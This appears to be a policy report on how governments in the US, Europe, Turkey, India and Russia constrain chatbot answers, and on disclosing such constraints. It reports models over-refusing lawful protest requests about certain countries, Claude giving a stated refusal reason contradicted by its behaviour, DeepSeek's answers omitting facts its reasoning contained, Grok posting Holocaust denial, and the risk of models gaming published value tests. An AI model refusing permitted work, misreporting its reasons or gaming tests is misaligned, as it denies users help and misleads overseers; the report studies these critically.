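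Neutrality can also conflict with truth. If someone asks whether human activity has caused most of the recent global warming, the accurate answer is yes, which disadvantages the view that the warming is natural. Truth-seeking requires that answer, while the Energy Department's clause, read literally, prohibits it as a default. Neither OMB nor the department says which principle prevails. A sensible contracting officer would apply truth-seeking to questions of fact and neutrality to questions of value, but people who disagree about politics often disagree about whether a question is one of fact or value.

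The order thus takes a side in a political dispute, while the clause is written to avoid doing so. The effect will depend largely on which complaints agencies pursue. If they act only on answers that mention discrimination, vendors will learn to avoid the subject, and a rule written to require neutrality will in effect require them to leave it out. The vagueness that the R Street Institute objects to makes this more likely, because a cautious vendor will avoid anything an official might call ideological.

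### Colorado and the charge of compelled speech

In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 with "reservations". The law covered AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature did not intend it to regulate opinions. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group. They also had to disclose the risks to customers and, in some cases, to the state's attorney general. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

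Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on 9 April 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argues that the law would treat its chatbot Grok as a high-risk system because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. The law exempts efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI says it would have to teach Grok the state's distinction between good and bad discrimination and make Grok's answers conform to a "highly politicized viewpoint". xAI argues that this would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment prohibits.

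The company makes three other constitutional claims. It argues that the law regulates business outside Colorado (xAI has no offices there), that key terms are too vague, and that the exemption denies people equal protection.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, the department argued on equal protection grounds that the law "compels discrimination", as Jenner & Block explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

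The exemption is a weak basis for the claim of compelled speech, because it permits programmes that increase diversity but does not require anyone to run one. xAI has a better argument based on the word "impact". Suppose that Grok ranks applicants for a sales job by their years of experience, and the ranking puts fewer women near the top. A developer who must guard against unequal results has a reason to change the ranking, even if every statement behind it is true. A defender of the law would reply that ranking job applicants is part of hiring, not a contribution to public debate. American employment law has restricted hiring tests with unjustified unequal effects since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and people don't generally regard those tests as the employer's opinions.

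That reply was awkward for Weiser because, according to xAI, he had called the bill "really problematic" in August 2025 and said it needed to be fixed. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reports that his office declined to comment when the Justice Department intervened.

The legislature responded by replacing the law. In May 2026, weeks before Senate Bill 24-205 would have taken effect, it passed Senate Bill 26-189, a much narrower act concerned mainly with disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the lawsuit was continuing, enforcement was suspended, and the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on detailed rules. Because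 the law that xAI challenged has been replaced, the court may never decide whether a duty to prevent discrimination compels a chatbot to speak.

### The federal claim about "truthful outputs"

The White House also opposes state AI laws by treating compliance with them as a form of deception. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order cited Colorado's original law as an example, which it said could "force AI models to produce false results".

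Nothing in Senate Bill 24-205 required developers to make their models state falsehoods. The claim is true only if developers would distort accurate answers to avoid liability, which is plausible for some rankings and scores but much less so for a chatbot's answers about history or science.

The FTC published its reply on 1 July 2026, at least three months late, as a proposal for public comment. The commissioners approved it 2–0. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other objective therefore misleads its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. Ordinary factual errors ("hallucinations") do not count as deception, because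 the company did not intend them.

The FTC extends this reasoning to state law, arguing that a company that steers its model to obey a state may still be deceiving its customers, and that federal law overrides a state law requiring such deception. In its announcement (2026), the agency says that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideological objectives. It objects to the replacement law because a developer might be liable when a customer uses its model to discriminate.

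An exception weakens the FTC's theory. A company can avoid the charge of deception by telling users, prominently and repeatedly, that its model pursues objectives they would not expect. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. But if disclosure prevents deception, a developer can comply with both laws by following Colorado's and telling users so, and there is no conflict that would let federal law override the state's. Arnold & Porter says the FTC would probably answer that state laws still obstruct the federal one by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, which is a much weaker claim than that Colorado requires companies to lie.

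The reasoning also applies beyond Colorado. If it is sound, a developer that shaped its model's answers to satisfy Chinese regulators and sold the same model to Americans without telling them would be deceiving them too. A developer that removed a subject to please a federal purchasing officer, and didn't disclose it, might also be deceiving its users.

Opponents of the proposal dispute both its reasoning and the FTC's power to adopt it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC's comments, 2026) argues that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other digital rights groups (EFF, 2026) object that the proposed statement would make the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" and that its vagueness would help officials put informal pressure on developers.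 In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) points out that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

The proposal centres on the reasonable principle that people who rely on a system for facts should know if its developer has secretly designed it to put something else first. Some companies may also welcome a federal argument against the growing patchwork of state rules. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed. Even a final version would be guidance on how the agency intends to enforce existing law, so its view of state laws would prevail only if the courts accepted it.

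### Requiring a fact and requiring an opinion

Several states require chatbot operators to give users certain notices. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which offer users a continuing social relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours in a long conversation. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice at the start of conversations with AI companions and every three hours after that.

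If the law requires the chatbot itself to say "I am an AI," that statement is a mandated position, but it is very different from a required view of Taiwan or systemic racism. The statement is true, anyone can check it, and the company knows it better than the user does. It describes only the product and does not affect the chatbot's other answers. A socialist and a libertarian can both repeat it without giving up any belief. American courts accordingly give states more room to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product than to require an opinion.

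Whether a required statement is factual or takes a side in a dispute depends on its exact words. A law that made a chatbot announce "I am a computer program" would require it to state a fact. Adding "and I cannot have feelings" would require it to take a position on a question that philosophers dispute, even though the two notices might look equally harmless. Similarly, a company can report as a fact that it tested a hiring tool for unequal results, but a required statement that the tool is "fair" would commit the company to one theory of fairness.

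### Whose speech is a model's answer?

The First Amendment limits government control of a model's answers only if those answers count as somebody's speech. xAI and Fentonmiller cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) in favour of protection. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as expression. Fentonmiller also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court gave video games full protection and held that the basic principles of free speech do not change with each new medium.

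But unlike a game's writers, who choose its dialogue, an AI developer has never seen most of its model's answers. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company that left its moderation decisions to an AI tool would still be making an expressive choice. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida heard a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

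Developers can argue that they express themselves through the design of the model. They choose its training data, reward some answers over others and write its instructions, much as an editor shapes a magazine without writing every article. This argument is strongest for answers the developer deliberately shaped and weakest for emergent bias, which nobody chose. The more a company presents its model as a neutral instrument, as xAI does when it describes Grok as answering only to evidence and reason, the harder it becomes to present the answers as the company's own message.

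The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, so users' rights could be another basis for protecting a model's output. The Florida judge allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' rights although she doubted that its output was speech. On this approach, a court could strike down a mandated slant without deciding who the speaker is, because the user loses an answer in either case. The practical result would be similar for a report's reader or an auditor, but the developer's own freedom to slant answers would be less secure.

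If the First Amendment protects model output, the cases xAI cites strongly support its position. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. The same principle would restrict federal officials. If the FTC punished developers for "ideological" answers, they could argue, as xAI does against Colorado, that the government is imposing its own idea of a balanced answer. The agency would probably reply that it punishes only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That defence works if the case concerns what a company told its customers about the model, but not if it depends on which political answers the agency considers accurate.

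Bans on output raise the same questions. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to a person's image, arguing that the law restricts speech too broadly. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Given those reasons, the ruling offers little guidance on how far a state may go in banning what a model produces. xAI has appealed.

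The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency that pays for a chatbot can ask for one that stays out of politics, just as it can decide the content of a leaflet it commissions. The Supreme Court set a limit on this freedom in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money for work against HIV only to organizations that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. The case concerned grants, and courts might treat software purchases differently, but the distinction between speech inside and outside what the government funds fits purchases well.

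The Energy Department's clause is probably permitted because it covers only systems that a contractor provides under the contract. Executive Order 14319 is more open to legal challenge because it restricts purchases to models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and developers usually train one model for all their customers. The condition affects only what the government bought if a vendor can satisfy an agency with a separate system prompt for federal users, but if the vendor has to retrain the model, all its other users get the government's version too.

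## Europe, India and other jurisdictions: speech law, orders and national values

Few governments outside China and the United States have written rules for a chatbot's opinions. Most have applied older laws on speech or ordered a company to take something down, but Russia has a statute that makes state support depend partly on a model's values.

### Speech laws written for people

In November 2025 Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, falsely claimed in a French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The post was still visible two days later and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Auschwitz museum drew attention to it (Heise's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*), and three French ministers reported Grok's posts to prosecutors (Israel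 National News). The Paris prosecutor's office added the posts to its investigation of X's algorithm, opened in July.

In 1990 the French parliament added Article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article prohibits publicly contesting the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. A chatbot can still describe the Holocaust, decline to answer, or explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. Developers can test a model for denial fairly easily by asking it about the gas chambers in a few hundred different ways and counting the answers that deny them.

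The offence covers only public statements. Anyone can read Grok's replies on X, but an answer in a private chat reaches one person, so a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that it was public. The same model could therefore expose its developer to prosecution in one product but not another.

The investigation has since grown. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, according to Berry's *France* (2026). That month the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences, alongside complicity in possessing child abuse images and the making of sexual deepfakes. Elon Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. On 6 May the prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda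 Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

One obstacle to a conviction over the Auschwitz post is that nobody at xAI wrote it. Newsday (2026) describes the suspected offence as complicity in denial by Grok, but complicity normally requires that someone else committed the crime, and a chatbot cannot be a defendant. According to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X*, prosecutors say experts they consulted believe safeguards could have prevented such output. That would help prove carelessness, but French criminal law generally requires intent for an offence of this kind, so the judges may want evidence that the company knew about the problem and accepted it.

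Grok's answers later changed. DW reports that the chatbot called the post wrong and said it had been deleted, and within days an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) found that Grok's answers about Auschwitz appeared historically accurate. xAI may have been responding to French law, the museum or the bad publicity. The corrected answer would be the same in each case, so an auditor cannot determine from it which of them mattered.

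X has called the investigation politically motivated. The US Justice Department has reportedly declined to help the French authorities because it considers them to be interfering with an American company protected by the First Amendment (Euronews' *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts* (2026)). American law does protect Holocaust denial. France can still act against X's office, staff and business in Europe, but it will have trouble obtaining evidence held in California.

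According to Israel National News, Holocaust denial is a crime in 14 EU countries. A 2008 EU framework decision requires every member state to punish public denial of genocide at least when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. National penalties differ widely, and Germany allows up to five years in prison. A developer that offers a single version of its model across Europe has to satisfy the strictest of these laws. A French conviction for Holocaust denial would be a poor guide to how courts would treat statements about disputed historical events, though, because the European Court of Human Rights treated Holocaust denial as a special case when it ruled for Doğu Perinçek.

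Defamation law is narrower and usually concerns one false claim about one person or organization. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok wrote that Campact, a German campaigning group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the sentence as xAI's own statement. Such an order is precise but hard to carry out, because a model can word the same claim in many ways.

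One crude solution is to block the name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because the chatbot had described him as a convicted criminal, when he had actually reported the crime. The filter kept ChatGPT from repeating the falsehood, but also from writing anything true about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

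### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU law and the law of each member state, so French law still defines the French offence. Under the DSA, platforms must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove a user's post. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to public debate, or face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

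The DSA protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as long as they don't know about the illegal content or remove it promptly once they do. X would struggle to use this protection for Grok's posts, because they come from the company's own system. The DSA's other duties are harder to apply to a chatbot that only answers users privately. The French case is one of several against Grok. *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok* also mentions British and EU investigations, which followed an international backlash.

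The EU's AI Act contains no list of approved or forbidden opinions. It requires chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's introductory recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, include the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content among these risks.

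Illegal content is defined in law, but "false" and "discriminatory" content is often lawful. A cautious developer might still suppress it to avoid a dispute with the regulator, which can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Such suppression would be hard to classify, because no provision of the Act requires it.

### Orders, advisories and blocks

A court order can restrict a chatbot's answers before any trial. On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the authorities accused the chatbot of insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. It was Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool (Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)). The order came from Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace and covered about 50 posts by internet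 law scholar Yaman Akdeniz's count, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation into the alleged offences, which carry up to four years in prison (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok*).

The order applied to posts that Grok had already written and did not set a rule for future answers. A developer that wants to avoid another order has to work out what counts as an insult. Jokes about Erdoğan are clearly risky. A blunt answer to a question about whether his economic policy caused inflation ought to be safe, but Turkish courts have interpreted the offence broadly. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the free speech of a man convicted over two Facebook posts about the president, and called on Turkey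 to change the law.

The block hid particular posts from readers in Turkey but did not change the model. A user there who asked Grok the same questions in private could have received the same answers, unless xAI changed the model or added a filter.

In September a broader order covered Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order under Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, No. 5651. X had not yet applied it when Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security* appeared. The public learned of the order from the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that monitors online censorship, and nobody had disclosed which court issued it (Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*). The grounds for the July order are also uncertain. Reuters cites insults, while the Stockholm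 Center for Freedom's September report adds national security. xAI could respond to a complaint about insults by making Grok more polite, but "national security" does not identify anything for it to correct.

India tried to set rules for many models at once. In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's IT rules. On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory to online platforms. It barred their AI models from permitting bias or discrimination or threatening the integrity of elections, and required companies to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. Startups protested, and two weeks later a second advisory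 replaced the permission requirement with a warning label but kept the clause on bias.

The advisory was not legislation, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had any power to require permission. It was backed by the threat that platforms that ignore the IT rules can lose their protection from liability for users' content. That threat is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the protection may never have covered a chatbot's answers.

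Google announced on 12 March 2024 that it had begun to restrict the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. The timing suggests that official pressure played a part, but Google had already planned similar limits for the American election and later applied them in other countries, so it may have wanted to avoid the subject anyway. Strictly speaking, the restriction was developer policy, because the advisory did not call for refusing election questions. Refusing was the easiest way to avoid answers that looked biased, but it also kept harmless information from voters.

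India's later rules deal more with the origin of content than with its viewpoint. Amendments to the IT rules in February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic audio and images. They also cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three, which leaves company lawyers little time to check whether the order is valid.

Governments can also block a whole chatbot. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 after users made it produce sexualized images of real people. The blocks were not about opinions, but they gave xAI a strong reason to change the product. DW reports that after the international backlash, X restricted some of Grok's image features, including edits that "undress" people.

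### Russia's test of traditional values

Russia's AI law of July 2026, No. 243-FZ, states "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" as a general principle. Large companies and business associations criticized the first draft, but the final law kept this provision (Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026)). A revised draft in June dropped a third official status, "trusted", which would have covered models in government and critical infrastructure, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026).

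*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that Article 6 makes the principle a condition for the two remaining statuses. A "sovereign" model must consist entirely of Russian components, while a "national" one may include foreign components with an open licence. Both require data centres in Russia and a developer that is at least half Russian-owned. OpenAI could not obtain either status whatever values its models expressed, so the values test applies only to Russian companies.

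The values come from a list in a Russian presidential decree on state policy, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809* (2022). An earlier draft of the AI law repeated much of the list, and T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* quotes its items, which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, collectivism and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". The list also includes dignity and human rights and freedoms. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave an unhappy marriage, encouraging her to stay supports a strong family, while encouraging her to decide for herself supports her dignity and freedom. An assessor could cite the same list to approve or reject either answer.

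The government has now proposed a way to decide such cases. In late November 2026 the digital ministry published a package of draft rules for comment (CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026)). The independent channel TV Rain describes the draft on values in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026):

1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, and proves that its servers are in Russia.
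2. It gives the testing laboratory unlimited access to the model through a programming interface.
3. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, puts test tasks to the model at the federal budget's expense.
4. The institute assesses the answers against reference data, partly with the help of other AI models.

The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027. A single institute would replace the several accredited laboratories in the earlier plan. The test tasks would be public and updated at most once a year.

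The reference data could make this test more prescriptive than China's. The Chinese standard lists risks for developers to avoid but contains no approved answers. If the Russian reference data consists of approved answers, developers will have good reason to copy them, and the state will supply the wording as well as the viewpoint. If it consists of broad criteria, the outcome will depend on the institute's judgment and any leanings in the assessing models. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders see what the state wants, but it would also let developers train on the exact questions, so a model could pass the test and behave differently on everything else.

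The test is voluntary but opens access to state support and government purchasing, BFM reports in *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The law does not ban foreign models, and sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for breaking it. Developers and large platforms must make it possible to label AI-generated content, but users decide whether to do so.

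The pressure will increase if the government uses its power to reserve whole fields for approved models. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list may be longer. If it came to include banking, developers would have to pass the otherwise voluntary test to sell to the entire industry. A bank already running a Chinese model on servers in Russia on 1 March 2027 could keep it until September 2032, but a bank starting a similar project a month later would have to choose a sovereign or national model.

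No source documents a change in a Russian model's answers caused by this law, and the evasions and replaced answers that researchers found in Yandex's assistant predate it. But the law has already influenced developers' work. In August 2026 Yandex presented the government with a plan for a national dataset for testing models' values (CNews, *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям*, 2026). As in China, a company is helping to write a test that it expects to take. An industry source quoted by Meduza expects Yandex's model to qualify as "national" and the state bank Sberbank's as "sovereign".

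Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, said the aim was to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could support it and promote its use in critical areas, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). President Vladimir Putin's reason was more ideological. TV Rain quoted him as saying that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly passes them on to its users. That concern is reasonable, since training gives models leanings that users rarely notice, but it applies equally to a model that passes on the values in a presidential decree. Disclosure would address the concern in both cases, while a values test addresses it only for people who share the official values.

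The law allows developers to build a national model on an open Chinese one, as the law firm Denuo points out, and the test may also miss foreign values that the model inherits this way. The assessors will look for conflicts with Russian positions. Russia also regards Taiwan as part of China, so DeepSeek's stock paragraph on Taiwan would probably pass.

### Do democratic speech laws differ in kind?

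Defenders of European speech laws often argue that these laws have nothing in common with authoritarian control of AI output. Critics such as Telegram founder Pavel Durov, who is under investigation in France, accuse the French authorities of using criminal law to suppress free speech. Three tests of the defenders' claim are how precise the laws are, whether courts review their use, and whether that use is on the public record, and the results do not all favour the same side.

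Precision is a better guide to whether a law is good than to whether the country that made it is a democracy. The French ban on Holocaust denial concerns a defined set of crimes, so there is little doubt about which answers break it. "Traditional values" and "insult" are much vaguer terms, but so are "bias" in India's advisory and "ideological dogmas" in the American executive order. Authoritarian rules can also be precise. Russia's ban on equating Soviet and Nazi aims specifies exactly what a model must not write, and China's standard has numerical pass marks.

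Court review is the defenders' best argument, provided that courts can rule against the government and the government obeys. Perinçek won his case against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights, and India's Supreme Court struck down a vague ban on "grossly offensive" online messages in 2015. A judge's approval alone is not enough. In Turkey, a judge approved the July order against Grok, but the offence of insulting the president was still in use nearly four years after the European Court had called for its reform. In China, regulators make decisions about a model before its release without publishing a ruling that others could examine. France provides a judicial process, but its judges have not yet decided whether anyone is liable for Grok's answer.

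Governments differ in how much they disclose about these rules and orders, and a government can be open about a rule that leaves its citizens very little freedom. The Paris prosecutor named the suspected offences in published statements, and the DSA requires an official order against illegal content to identify the authority, the legal basis and the means of appeal. The Turkish order of September 2025 became public only through İFÖD. India, a democracy with independent courts, keeps its website blocking orders confidential by rule. Russia put its draft values test on a public website and proposes to publish the questions.

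These tests omit whom a rule protects, which may matter more. Turkey's law on insults protects the president and China's rules protect the ruling party, whereas France's ban on Holocaust denial does not shield its government from criticism. This test, too, distinguishes individual rules rather than types of government, because India is a democracy and the answer that provoked its advisory was about its own prime minister. The claim of a difference in kind therefore holds for the French law compared with China's rules or Turkey's law on insults, but not for everything a democratic government asks of a chatbot.

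The table compares the main rules, including those of China and the United States.

| Rule | Demand on answers | Legal force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 24 bis | No public denial of the Holocaust | Criminal statute | Up to one year in prison and €45,000 |
| Turkey, laws on insults | No insults to the president, Atatürk or religious values | Criminal statutes and blocking orders | Up to four years in prison; blocked content |
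| India, advisory of March 2024 | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Advisory based on existing rules | Possible loss of protection from liability |
| Russia, Law No. 243-FZ | Conformity with Russian law and traditional values | Condition for official status | No specific penalty yet; no status without a pass |
| China, Interim Measures | Core socialist values and no prohibited content | Binding rules with a recommended standard | Warning, correction or suspension |
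| United States, Executive Order 14319 | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Condition of federal purchases | Loss of the contract and removal costs |

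## Deciding whether a legal constraint should be disclosed

France's ban on Holocaust denial and China's content rules are public, but neither shows which of a chatbot's answers a developer changed to comply. Developers have to decide whether to disclose those changes, and to whom. Someone reading a single answer and an inspector examining the whole model need different information.

| Audience | What it could do with the information | What it would need |
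|---|---|---|
| The user reading an answer | Allow for the slant, look elsewhere or complain | A notice on that answer, naming the country and the restriction |
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Count restrictions, compare companies and criticize the government | A record of official demands and how the company responded |
| A business or government buyer | Choose another model, correct for the constraint or warn its own customers | A description, before purchase, of what is in the model and what is only in a filter |
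| An auditor or regulator | Check that the model has the constraints the law requires and no others | The orders themselves, with the instructions and training examples that carry them out |

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) recommends notices for users, public explanations of government requests, and standard documents for buyers. Meta created and funds the Board, which reviews the company's content decisions.

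Disclosing a constraint to one audience does not necessarily inform another. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and the AI company G42 are building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. The government would know about that slant because it had asked for it, but the civil servants using the chatbot might not.

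### The case for disclosure

A reader who knows that a newspaper supports the government can allow for that when reading its election coverage. Chatbot users can do the same only if they know about a slant, and a steered answer shows no sign of one. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek's written reasoning contained facts that its final answers left out.

People who oppose mandates altogether also have a reason to want disclosure. The R Street Institute argues that users should choose the models that serve them best, and that competition will correct bias better than any government can. But users need to know about a model's bias before they can reject the model for it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants developers to publish the values and "behavioral objectives" in their systems, so that people can judge models without the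 government dictating those values.

A trustworthy notice of a legal constraint has to be based on the developer's own records, because the chatbot's stated reasons are a poor substitute. In the Oversight Board's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused four of five requests for a protest flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one refusal, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the king of Thailand and mentioned the laws against insulting the Thai monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable accounts of why a model refused.

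The same tests suggest that speech restrictions can affect people who are not subject to them. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies, in English and from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14 percent of requests about five places where people can criticize them freely, such as Chile and Japan. Someone in Brisbane may therefore get less help with a lawful protest against the Saudi government than with one against the British government. The models differed greatly. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the freer places and 30 percent about the others.

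The Board could not tell whether developers had deliberately created the difference or the models had absorbed it from their training data. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so national law cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues better isolated the effect of the country by changing only the setting in otherwise identical requests. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, even among open-weight models. A foreign company that builds on such a model may unknowingly pass the restriction on to its customers, and a developer cannot disclose a constraint that it has not discovered.

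Disclosure could also make governments answerable for their demands. A minister who has to defend a demand in public may ask for less, or not ask at all. In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, called for transparency when governments prohibit or require particular AI answers (ITIF, 2023).

Governments have revealed little about what they ask of AI companies. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes freedom of information requests that the Oversight Board sent to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' replies, or had asked companies to include or exclude particular information or opinions. No agency supplied the information. Most said that they held none or had no relevant policy.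 India's IT ministry was among them, although in 2024 it had publicly told platforms to keep bias out of their AI models. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny holding most of the information, and India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets.

Many of these agencies may have made no demands. Unless the companies publish the demands they receive, the public cannot tell whether an agency made none or its demands were concealed.

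### Evidence from search and social media

Search engines had to decide whether to disclose legal constraints years before chatbots did. On 31 May 2012 Google began warning users in mainland China when they typed a word that would trigger the Great Firewall, the country's internet filter, and probably break their connection. According to GreatFire's *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship*, the authorities blocked the file containing the warning within a day. Google moved the file, and the authorities blocked it again. Google then built the warning into its home page, so the authorities could not block it without blocking Google altogether.

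The warning lasted there for about six months. In December Google removed it and deleted the help page explaining it, even though the company had solved the technical problem. Engadget's *Google quietly removed search warning message in China in early December 2012* (2013) reports that Google confirmed the removal but that its reason was unclear. GreatFire, which monitors Chinese censorship, inferred a deal with the government. The article also quotes a source in China who told the Guardian that Google had found the technical dispute "counterproductive".

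Twitter left a more useful record. When a government made a valid demand, the company usually hid the tweet only in that country and added a tag naming the country to the tweet's data. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, searched a 1 percent sample of all tweets for this tag and found 583,437 withheld tweets from 2012 to 2020. Twitter's own reports listed 28,370 tweets and 3,215 whole accounts for the same period. The figures are not directly comparable, because the dataset also includes retweets and tweets from accounts withheld as a whole.

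The tags also showed what each government wanted to hide, which a total would not show. In Turkey, the most common hashtags among the censored users concerned the army's operation against Kurdish forces in Afrin, Syria. In Germany and France, they included white supremacist slogans. Someone who supports the French restrictions but opposes the Turkish ones needs this information.

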